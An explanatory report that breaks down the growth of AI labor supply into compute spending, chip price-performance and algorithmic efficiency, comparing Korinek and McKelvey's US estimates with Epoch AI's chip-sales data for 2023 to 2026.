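# What drives the growth of AI labor supply: spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency

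## How AI labor supply is measured and split into three factors

AI labor supply is the amount of work that AI systems can do in a given period with the computing power available to run them. It grows when companies spend more on computing power, when chip makers offer more computing power per dollar, and when researchers find ways to do the same work with fewer operations. All three have been happening at once for several years, and people who forecast the economic effects of AI disagree about which matters most. Which one matters most affects how long the growth can last, because companies may run out of money to spend long before researchers run out of ideas for better software, or the other way round.

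### Labor that money can buy

In most growth economics, workers are the input that investment cannot multiply. A country can turn part of this year's output into factories, but the number of its workers depends on births and migration, which respond slowly to money if they respond at all. An AI system that can do a worker's job breaks that pattern, because output can buy chips and chips can run more copies of the system. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the change as

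Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K ordinary capital such as buildings, L human labor, and M machines in the form of AI compute and robots. The plus sign is the important part. It makes a unit of machine work a perfect stand-in for a unit of human work, and M, unlike L, is something people can manufacture.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an AI worker costs roughly $15,000. The paper starts from a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, and divides this by the 2 × 10^18 or so operations a year that a dollar of machine-learning hardware supplied at the prices it used. In the paper's growth model, the stock of AI workers grows by AI investment divided by the price per worker, minus the workers lost to depreciation. The $15,000 figure rests on the strong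 assumption that software gets as much out of each operation as the brain does. Under a different assumption the price would change, but the number of AI workers would still be an amount of compute divided by the compute that one worker needs.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the quantity of each kind of work done as L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. AI labor, Q/α, can grow because Q rises or because α falls. The value of α varies enormously between tasks, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) suggests it as a natural measure of a task's complexity. If nobody knows how to make a computer do the work, α is infinite and no amount of compute supplies any labor.

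That last case is why any count of "AI workers" needs care. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. A growth model that merges the two implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to replacing a capable model with many weak ones. AI labor supply is the quantity of work on tasks AI can already do, so it can grow tenfold without AI learning to do anything new.

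### The identity

With that restriction, AI labor supply is a product of four terms:

AI labor = dollars × compute per dollar × share of compute used for inference × work per unit of compute

AI labor supply is the product of four factors: compute spending, price-performance (compute per inflation-adjusted dollar), the share of compute used for inference, and algorithmic efficiency (work per unit of compute). Inference is the computing that runs a finished model, while training is the computing that creates it. The inference share is an unlikely source of lasting growth because it cannot exceed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference. Using all of it for inference would have multiplied OpenAI's AI labor by about 2.3, but only once, and would have left no compute for training new models. *Measuring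 the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) assumes that half of compute in the United States goes to inference, because hardly any data exist. Holding the share fixed leaves the other three factors.

Epoch AI's estimate also shows how much guesswork the last term involves. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips. About 480,000 of these were used for inference, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, the word fragment that language models read and write, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on message counts, was about 20 trillion, and the combined median was 19 trillion.

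Turning tokens into workers is harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make the same tokens equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing computing operations by those of a human brain, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, would have given about 100,000 workers.

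Nobody knows the level of AI labor supply to within a factor of ten. Its growth is easier to estimate, because the unknown exchange rate between tokens and workers appears in both this year's figure and last year's, and cancels out of their ratio if it has not changed.

### Growth factors and log shares

A growth factor is the multiple by which a quantity changes in a year, so 2.5× means it becomes 2.5 times as large. AI labor is calculated by multiplying its terms together, so its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. If, in a hypothetical year, compute spending doubles, price-performance rises 1.25×, algorithmic efficiency rises 4×, and the inference share stays the same, AI labor grows by 2 × 1.25 × 4, or 10×.

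Logarithms can split that tenfold growth among the three factors because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A factor's log share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total. Percentage increases don't work as shares because the three increases of 100%, 25% and 300% add up to 425%, while AI labor rose by 900%. Removing one factor at a time doesn't work either. Without the extra spending, AI labor would have grown 5×, leaving it half as large as it became. Without the algorithmic gain, it would have grown 2.5×, leaving it three quarters smaller. Those two losses alone add up to more than 100% of the final quantity.

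| | Growth factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 2× | 0.30 | 30% |
| Price-performance | 1.25× | 0.10 | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 4× | 0.60 | 60% |
| AI labor | 10× | 1.00 | 100% |

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the shares. Log shares can also be read as counting doublings. A fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is two doublings and a twofold gain in spending is one, so efficiency gets twice the credit.

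### Purchases and the installed stock

The word "dollars" in the identity is ambiguous because companies buy chips in one year and run them for several, so the compute in use today reflects several years of purchases. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation model of AI automation, the stock of compute loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. New chips add compute equal to the money invested in them times the price-performance of chips on sale at the time.

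Suppose a company has long bought 100 units of compute a year. Its stock has settled at about 333 units, where the 30% lost each year equals the 100 units bought. If the company doubles its purchases to 200 units a year, its stock a year later is only 433, a growth factor of 1.3×, and takes years to level off near 667. This lag is hard to see when purchases grow fast and steadily. If a company buys 2.5× as much compute every year, its stock also grows 2.5× a year, and 72% of that stock comes from the latest year's purchases. The two growth rates differ when growth in purchases speeds up or slows down.

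Korinek and McKelvey avoid the lag by measuring spending as rent. They estimate the chip-hours in use from the electricity consumption of data centers, then multiply by hourly rental prices, which they hold constant over time for each type of chip. This rent pays for one year's use of the whole installed stock, so the identity holds as written. If spending means purchases instead, the chips bought over the years have to be added up first. A published figure for "AI spending" can refer to either rent or purchases.

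Hardware and software improvements also take effect at different speeds because of the stock of installed chips. A better chip design raises compute per dollar only for new chips, while a better algorithm can run on every chip already installed.

### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency also needs to be split, into training efficiency and inference efficiency. Training efficiency rises when creating a model of a given ability takes fewer operations. Inference efficiency rises when running the model takes fewer operations, and this is the efficiency that changes how many AI workers a given stock of inference chips can support. A developer trains a model once and can then run it on any number of chips, but each use takes additional compute. If a new method cuts the cost of training to a third, and the resulting model needs as many operations per token as before,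 the developer saves money but the inference chips support the same number of workers. Tadepalli therefore compares gains in inference efficiency, not training efficiency, to population growth among automated researchers.

Training efficiency still affects AI labor supply indirectly. A developer can move the training chips it no longer needs to inference, or use the savings to train a small model for longer, until it matches a larger one that costs more to run. Based on earlier empirical work, *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times more inference compute can make up for about ten times less training compute, within limits, and that the reverse trade also works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a rougher rule, that doubling effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) halves the cost of running a model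 of a given ability.

Training figures often stand in for inference figures, partly because of links like these and partly because data on inference are scarce. Tadepalli's one direct estimate of inference efficiency comes from a few models over a short period, so the paper pools it with three estimates from training, while acknowledging that training efficiency is not the relevant measure.

### The rule against double counting

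Outsiders rarely see how many operations a task takes, but they do see prices. Much of the evidence on efficiency therefore consists of fixed-capability prices, which track the price of reaching a given score or completing a given task over time. The price of a task equals the price of compute, times the compute the task needs, times the seller's markup. In the hypothetical year above, the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.25 and tasks needed a quarter as much compute, so with a constant markup the price of a task fell by a factor of five.

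The growth of AI labor can be correctly calculated in two ways. Spending doubled and each dollar bought five times as many tasks, which gives 10×. Alternatively, physical compute grew 2.5× (twice the dollars, 1.25× the compute per dollar) and each unit of compute did four times the work, which also gives 10×. The fivefold fall in the price per task already includes the improvement in chips, so multiplying it by the 2.5× growth in physical compute counts that improvement twice and wrongly gives 12.5×.

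Korinek and McKelvey follow this rule. For inference, they apply a price decline of about 16× a year at fixed performance to dollar spending. They can't observe such a price for training, so they apply an estimated algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3× a year to physical compute.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not quite keep the three factors separate. They calculate that the "AI population" could grow 25× a year, from 2.5× more physical compute for inference and 10× better inference efficiency. But they base the 10× on token prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips, which the 2.5× already includes. If price-performance rose by, say, 1.25× a year, the 25× should be 20×. Their second argument for the 10× does not use prices. It is that effective training compute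 grows about that fast and inference efficiency rises in step with it. This avoids the double counting, but more than half of that growth, on a log scale, comes from developers using more physical compute for training, so the efficiency gain depends on spending on larger training runs.

Markups are a further problem because a seller who accepts a thinner margin lowers the price of a task without getting more work out of a chip. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the algorithmic part, they looked only at open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for a markup because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a price decline of about 3× a year. Korinek and McKelvey have no such correction, so they have to assume that margins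 held roughly steady.

### Accounting and causation

We can't tell from log shares, even perfectly measured ones, what would have happened if one factor had stopped growing, because the factors affect each other. In *GATE*, hardware and software efficiency improve at rates that depend on how much is spent on researching them. Chip sales help fund the next chip design, and researchers test new algorithms on purchased compute. Efficiency also affects spending, since cheaper AI work can attract more customers, whose payments fund more compute. Spending can also worsen price-performance if it grows faster than chip production can expand. New chip factories often take around two years to build, and in *GATE* the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion.

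In the invented year, spending had a log share of 30%. If spending had no effect on the other two factors, keeping it flat (measured as rent, so that there is no lag) would have cut the growth of AI labor from 10× to 5×, a 30% loss in logarithms. But if one of the two doublings in algorithmic efficiency came from experiments on newly added chips, flat spending would have removed that doubling too. AI labor would then have grown only 2.5×, a 60% loss, even though the table of log shares would be the same.

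## What the accounts for 2023 to 2025 show

Two sets of estimates are detailed enough to put numbers into the identity. Korinek and McKelvey cover all three factors for the United States, and on their figures algorithmic efficiency was the largest source of growth in 2025 and better hardware the smallest. Epoch AI covers only spending and price-performance, for AI chips sold worldwide, and on its figures price-performance overtook spending as the larger source of growth in 2025. Both can be roughly right, because Korinek and McKelvey's figures describe all the chips in use and Epoch AI's describe only the chips sold that year.

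### Compute and spending in the United States

Korinek and McKelvey infer compute from electricity, starting with projections published in 2024 of data centers' power use. For a given mix of chips, computing output rises in proportion to power. They convert total energy into the hours each type of chip ran, using its power draw and its share of the installed stock. They then multiply those hours by each chip's speed to get physical compute, and by its hourly rent to get spending.

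| Year | Compute spending ($ billion) | Growth factor | Compute (million H100-equivalents) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.9 | | 1.09 | |
| 2024 | 90.5 | 2.45× | 3.41 | 3.12× |
| 2025 | 219.2 | 2.42× | 10.7 | 3.14× |

Compute grew faster than spending because companies moved to newer chips that do more per dollar. The figures include no other hardware gains, such as falling rents for H100s, because Korinek and McKelvey fix each chip's rent at the lowest contract rate available. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 report on the rental market, one-year H100 contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, so rents must have been falling for at least part of the period. If so, true spending grew more slowly than the table shows and price-performance grew faster. Physical compute would be unchanged, since it is derived from electricity.

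The electricity figures are also a weakness, because the 2025 row depends on analysts' 2024 forecasts. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey add up estimates of global chip sales to get a stock of chips, then value the use of that stock. By this measure, spending grew 3.9× in 2024 and 2.7× in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography. The growth rates are close for 2025, but the gap for 2024, between 3.9× and 2.45×, is large.

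### From compute to output

Korinek and McKelvey base their even split between inference and training on anecdotal accounts. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025 and $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. Inference's share at that one company was therefore about 40%, which is roughly consistent with an even split. If the true share stayed the same from year to year, an error in the split changes the estimated level of inference output but not its growth.

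Their fixed-capability prices for inference come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. They sort the models into tiers by benchmark performance and track the price of the cheapest model in each tier monthly. A new, more capable tier enters the index the month after it appears, so its arrival isn't counted as a price change. The index fell about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35× as many tokens at the same level of performance.

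More tokens did not mean proportionally more work, though, because models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2× longer each year. A dollar therefore bought only 16× as many answers. This correction has a slight mismatch, because it combines the prices of tokens that a model reads with growth in the number of tokens that it writes. The 16× is right only if both kinds of token became cheaper at the same rate.

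For training, their efficiency gain of about 3× a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated the annual decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

On these assumptions, US inference output grew 39× in 2024 and 38.5× in 2025, while training output grew 8.8× and 8.9×. Averaging inference and training growth gives the figure in the paper's abstract, that total AI production grew over 2,000% a year. The paper's "AI GDP" grew even faster, by about 2,600% a year. This measure also includes sellers' markups and subtracts inputs such as electricity, which grew more slowly than output.

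Only the inference figure measures AI labor supply. Training output adds to the stock of models. Korinek and McKelvey apply the same 16× efficiency factor to both years, so the similarity between the years is not evidence of a steady trend in efficiency.

### The split for 2025

Dividing the growth in compute (3.14×) by the growth in spending (2.42×) gives a hardware gain of 1.30×. Dividing the growth in inference output (38.5×) by the growth in compute leaves 12.3× for inference efficiency. The table also shows what the split would be if inference efficiency had improved only as fast as training efficiency.

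| | With the inference deflator | Log share | With the training deflator | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 2.42× | 24% | 2.42× | 40% |
| Price-performance | 1.30× | 7% | 1.30× | 12% |
| Everything else | 12.3× | 69% | 2.8× | 48% |
| Total | 38.5× | 100% | 8.9× | 100% |

Falling rents would not change these shares much. If the rent on every type of chip had fallen by 15% in 2025, spending would have grown 2.06× and price-performance 1.52×. With the inference deflator, the shares would then be 21% for spending, 12% for price-performance and 67% for algorithmic efficiency.

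The choice of deflator matters far more. Algorithmic efficiency is the largest contributor with either deflator, but its lead over spending is 45 percentage points with one and about 8 with the other. It would lose first place only if its true growth factor were below that of spending, 2.42×. Economists disagree about how to build a price index for AI. Sellers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a median price change of zero among 203 models priced in both July and August. A price index therefore depends almost entirely on how one compares new models with old ones.

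### What the residual contains

The 12.3× is the fall in prices that remains after removing the one hardware gain Korinek and McKelvey can calculate, so it was not measured directly. It includes better algorithms and anything else that made answers cheaper.

Sellers' margins are the clearest example, since any fall in them is counted in the residual. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins held steady, citing a finding that AI companies earn positive but modest gross margins on inference. But that finding doesn't rule out much larger margins two years ago.

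Epoch AI reports that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40% in 2025, meaning that compute and other direct costs took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. If a seller's margin fell from 80% to 40% in a single year, which would be a very large drop, its prices would fall threefold with no change in costs. That would still leave about 4× of the 12.3× unexplained. For margins to account for all of it, the starting margin would have to be about 95%. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of margins by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. They found that closed models' prices fell faster, but the difference was smaller than the part they attribute to algorithms.

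The residual also contains some hardware progress. Korinek and McKelvey measure a chip by its peak number of operations, and they note that this understates the gains from newer chips, which also have more memory and faster connections. These improvements help because running a large model often involves waiting for data, and a later estimate suggests that they help a great deal. Epoch AI reported on its *AI chips* page in November 2026 that the world's capacity in plain operations grew 2.6× in a year, while capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6×. The figure for agentic inference comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

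The ratio of the two is about 1.8. If the same ratio had applied to American chips in 2025, the hardware gain would have been 2.3× instead of 1.30×, and the remainder would have been 6.9×. The shares would then be 24% for spending, 23% for hardware and 53% for everything else. The ratio comes from a different year and a particular kind of work, so this calculation is only an illustration, but the 7% share for hardware still looks too low.

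### Price-performance of the chips sold worldwide

Epoch AI measures hardware progress in a more direct way. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Popular chips count for more, so the series tracks what companies bought, mostly Nvidia hardware, rather than the best value on the market. "Performance" is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and dollar amounts are in late-2025 dollars.

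Performance per dollar rose 49% a year on a trend line through the twelve quarters, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It rose only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched from the H100 and related chips to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Because so much of the rise came in one burst, the estimate depends on how the trend is calculated. The first and last quarters alone (5.6 × 10^11 and 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar) imply growth of about 40% a year, near the bottom of the interval.

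Adding up spending in Epoch AI's quarterly table gives a split for each year:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billion 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in compute sold | Log shares, spending / hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38.9 | | | | |
| 2024 | 120.3 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 85% / 15% |
| 2025 | 196.0 | 1.63× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 43% / 57% |

These are shares of the growth in physical compute, so they exclude algorithmic efficiency. In 2024, companies spent three times as much on chips as in 2023, mostly on a design that had been on sale since 2022. In 2025, spending grew by 63%, but a dollar spent on the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, bought more than twice the performance of a dollar spent on an H100. Price cuts on existing chips contributed little. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Over the two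 years, spending grew 5.0× and price-performance 2.35×, so spending accounts for about two thirds of the increase.

### How firm is hardware's lead in 2025?

Hardware's lead over spending in 2025 is small enough that the choice of measure can reverse it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in newly installed compute in 2025 at 2.7× rather than 3.1×. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database defines by 8-bit operations, which developers now widely use. The difference probably comes from the GB300, which is much faster than the earlier GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic but about equally fast in 8-bit. With compute growing 2.7× and spending 1.63×, the log shares for 2025 are 49% for spending and 51% for hardware.

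About a tenth of the money in 2024 went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market and that offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Its sales collapsed after the April 2025 ban, which also helped to raise the average performance per dollar of the chips sold that year. Without the H20 in either year, hardware's share in 2025 would be 52%. Excluding the H20 and counting only 8-bit operations would give spending the larger share, about 54%.

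Chip prices are also uncertain. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not its prices, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by an assumed price, as its *Methodology* page explains. An error in the assumed price therefore affects the price-performance figures but not the spending figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives about 2.5 million. If the model's count is lower because the assumed prices were too high, buyers got more performance for their money than the series shows, and hardware's lead in 2025 was larger. The gap could also have other causes, such as a mistake in dividing revenue between chip generations.

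A further bias comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Epoch AI values these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin like the one Nvidia charges its customers. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e looks nearly six times as good per dollar as an H100. The two companies' newest designs made up a small part of spending in 2025, so they can't have affected the trend much so far, but they could if more of the market moves to in-house chips.

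### Why the two accounts differ

Spending accounts for 77% of the growth in physical compute in 2025 in Korinek and McKelvey's figures, but 43% in Epoch AI's. Most of that gap comes from the difference between measuring the stock of chips in use and the flow of chips sold. A new generation of chips can make up most sales within a year, but many older chips remain in use, so the average chip in use improves more slowly than the average chip sold.

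One can check this by turning Epoch AI's sales into a stock. Adding up all the chips sold since the start of 2023, with no retirements, and averaging the totals at the end of each quarter gives a rough measure of the chips available in each year. Between 2024 and 2025 the purchase cost of that stock grew 2.55×, its performance grew 3.7×, and its performance per dollar therefore grew 1.46×. Spending's share is now 71%, not far from 77%, even though the underlying sales are exactly the same. (Including chips from before 2023 would change the growth rates a little.)

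The rest of the gap has several possible causes, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or module, while rent also covers servers, buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit. If these other costs don't fall as fast as the chip's cost per operation, renters gain less than buyers. Geography probably matters less, since Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States.

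Chips also take time to install after they are sold. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI calculates that only 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Many of the Blackwell chips that gave hardware its lead in sales during 2025 did not start running until 2026.

The stock of chips is the relevant measure for AI labor supply, because work comes from running chips. Sales are an early sign of where the stock is heading. If price-performance had stopped improving at the end of 2025, the average chip in use would have kept improving for a while as newer chips made up more of the stock.

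### What has happened since 2025

Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025 because its estimates of later sales are incomplete, but its other data allow a rough split between spending and hardware for 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, shows the compute of newly sold chips growing 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, in line with a projection of $770 billion for the year. If spending on chips also grew 1.7× a year, price-performance must have grown about 1.47× a year, very close to the 49% trend. Spending would then account for 58% of the growth in new compute and hardware for 42%.

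That average may hide another uneven period. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new compute has slowed further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 include no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Performance per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, before Blackwell arrived, and the same may have happened in the months before Rubin.

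For companies that rent their compute, existing chips provided less compute per dollar in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. Demand had exceeded supply, and memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had increased. A series based on chip prices alone would miss the increase in server prices. Extending Korinek and McKelvey's method to 2026 with fixed rental prices would underestimate the growth in spending and overestimate the growth in compute per dollar.

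Spending at the leading developers has grown much faster than in the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's is growing 3× a year. Part of this growth does not add to the world's supply of AI labor, because the two companies are also taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used only 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have room to keep outgrowing the industry for a few more years.

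## The case that spending is the main source

By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, spending supplied only 24% of the growth in US inference output in 2025, or 40% if inference efficiency improved no faster than training efficiency. Spending could still be considered the main source because its share is much larger in the training of frontier models, and because it arguably pays for much of the progress in chips and algorithms that is counted under the other two factors. If that is right, the growth of AI labor depends heavily on how long companies can keep raising their budgets.

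### The cost of frontier training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. These estimates imply that compute per dollar has grown 1.43× a year, close to the 1.49× that Epoch AI finds for AI chips. On a log scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute (log 3.5 / log 5).

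Developers have increased the compute used in training runs by using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. Epoch AI estimates a run's cost from the size of its cluster and how long the run occupies it, so doubling either the number of chips or the training time doubles the estimated cost. The growing number of chips has probably been the largest driver of compute growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

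Three well-known models give a similar answer to the trend lines:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Cost (2023 dollars) | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600× and cost grew about 250×, so spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute on a log scale. The costs are rounded to one digit, so this share could be off by a few percentage points.

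Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate that costs grew more slowly, by 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0× to 2.9×. If costs grew 2.4× a year while compute grew 5×, spending's share would fall to 54%, but compute per dollar would have more than doubled every year, much faster than chips improved. The two trends start four years apart and probably cover different sets of models.

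Spending can still be the largest source of growth when algorithmic efficiency is included. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, effective training compute grows 15× a year. Spending then accounts for 46% of the growth, algorithms for 41% and hardware for 13%. Spending's lead is narrow and disappears if algorithms improve faster than 3.5× a year.

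These figures cover creating models, though, and AI labor comes from running them. The 5× growth in the largest runs is also faster than that of American compute, which grew about 3× a year in 2024 and 2025. If both rates held, the largest runs would take a growing share of all chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

In December 2026, Anthropic gave reason to doubt the 5× trend itself. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many of them considerably less. That is under five times the compute of GPT-4, whereas three years of growth at 5× a year would have produced a 125-fold increase. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure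 covers only "most" models. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Spending would still account for most of the growth in raw training compute even if the estimate of that growth were revised down by a fairly large amount. If training compute had actually grown 3× a year and compute per dollar had still risen 1.43× a year, spending would have grown 2.1× a year and accounted for 68% of the growth. The revision would do more to weaken the idea that raw training compute explains how good the models have become. It would also raise the question of where the money goes, since Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4× a year.

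### Money behind chips and algorithms

Some of the spending goes to research. Epoch AI broke down the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments as well as the final run. Hardware made up 47 to 67% of the cost, research staff 29 to 49% and energy the rest. A larger budget therefore buys more people to look for better algorithms and more chips to test their ideas on. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists difficulty running experiments among the disadvantages of companies with so little compute.

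The causes of Anthropic's recent progress are disputed, and the size of each one's estimated contribution can change substantially when research compute is counted. The research organization METR spent 11 weeks examining the company in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The evidence was incomplete because Anthropic redacted much of what METR considered most informative, and the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

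Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that AI assistants which write experiments faster also make it worth buying more chips to run them. The argument uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, labor alone would have to grow 3.5× to double the pace of progress. If compute grows in step with labor, doubling both is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the acceleration. With that adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This estimate assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion to labor, which it had a strong incentive to do.

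Chip sales similarly fund chip design. Progress may not need spending to keep rising, because a constant research budget still pays for new ideas every year. How much algorithmic gains depend on growing compute is a separate empirical question.

Part of the growth in spending also reflects higher prices. In spring 2026, Microsoft planned capital expenditure of $190 billion for the year, 61% more than in 2025. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming*, $25 billion of that came from higher component prices. Without that $25 billion, the increase would have been about 40%, so roughly a third of the planned growth would buy no extra equipment.

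### Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers spending

Epoch AI argued in an essay that AI companies would need more chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable ones. The essay was written in the weeks after the release, when many commentators expected companies to need fewer chips. Others had already made Epoch AI's argument by invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase its total consumption. Epoch AI considered the paradox a poor guide because the effect varies so much between markets. For example, greater efficiency has often raised water use, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money.

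The essay relies instead on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs, such as human labor. This elasticity, σ, measures how strongly buyers switch towards an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is constant, then

(spending on AI) / (spending on other inputs) ∝ (price of AI / price of other inputs)^(1 − σ)

When σ is above one, the exponent is negative, so AI's share of spending rises as its price falls. Economists call AI a gross substitute for the other inputs in this case. When σ is below one, AI is a gross complement, and its share of spending falls as its price falls.

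A hypothetical firm has a fixed budget of $100 and spends $10 on AI and $90 on everything else. Better algorithms then cut the price of AI work to a quarter, with the price of compute unchanged.

| Elasticity | New spending on AI | AI work bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.26 | 2.1× |
| 1 | $10.00 | 4× |
| 2 | $30.77 | 12.3× |

With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of AI spending to other spending rises fourfold, from 10:90 to 40:90, so the firm spends $30.77 of its $100 on AI. It rents three times as much compute, although each task needs only a quarter as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm gets twice as much AI work and cuts its compute bill almost in half.

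Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect AI to behave like the bottom row. First, better algorithms raise the performance developers can expect from a training run of a given size, which makes large runs more attractive. DeepSeek's main innovations were of this kind, while distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) mostly helps others catch up. Second, cheaper AI services can replace other inputs, above all human labor. Meta's plans for its Muse model fit this reasoning. Meta finds Muse very compute-intensive to run, but *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to make it over ten times more cost-efficient within a year, which would let Meta run it profitably at scale.

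As evidence, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. That disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't measure the elasticity. Models also became much more capable over those years, and investors came to expect much more of them. Either change could have raised spending even if the elasticity were below one.

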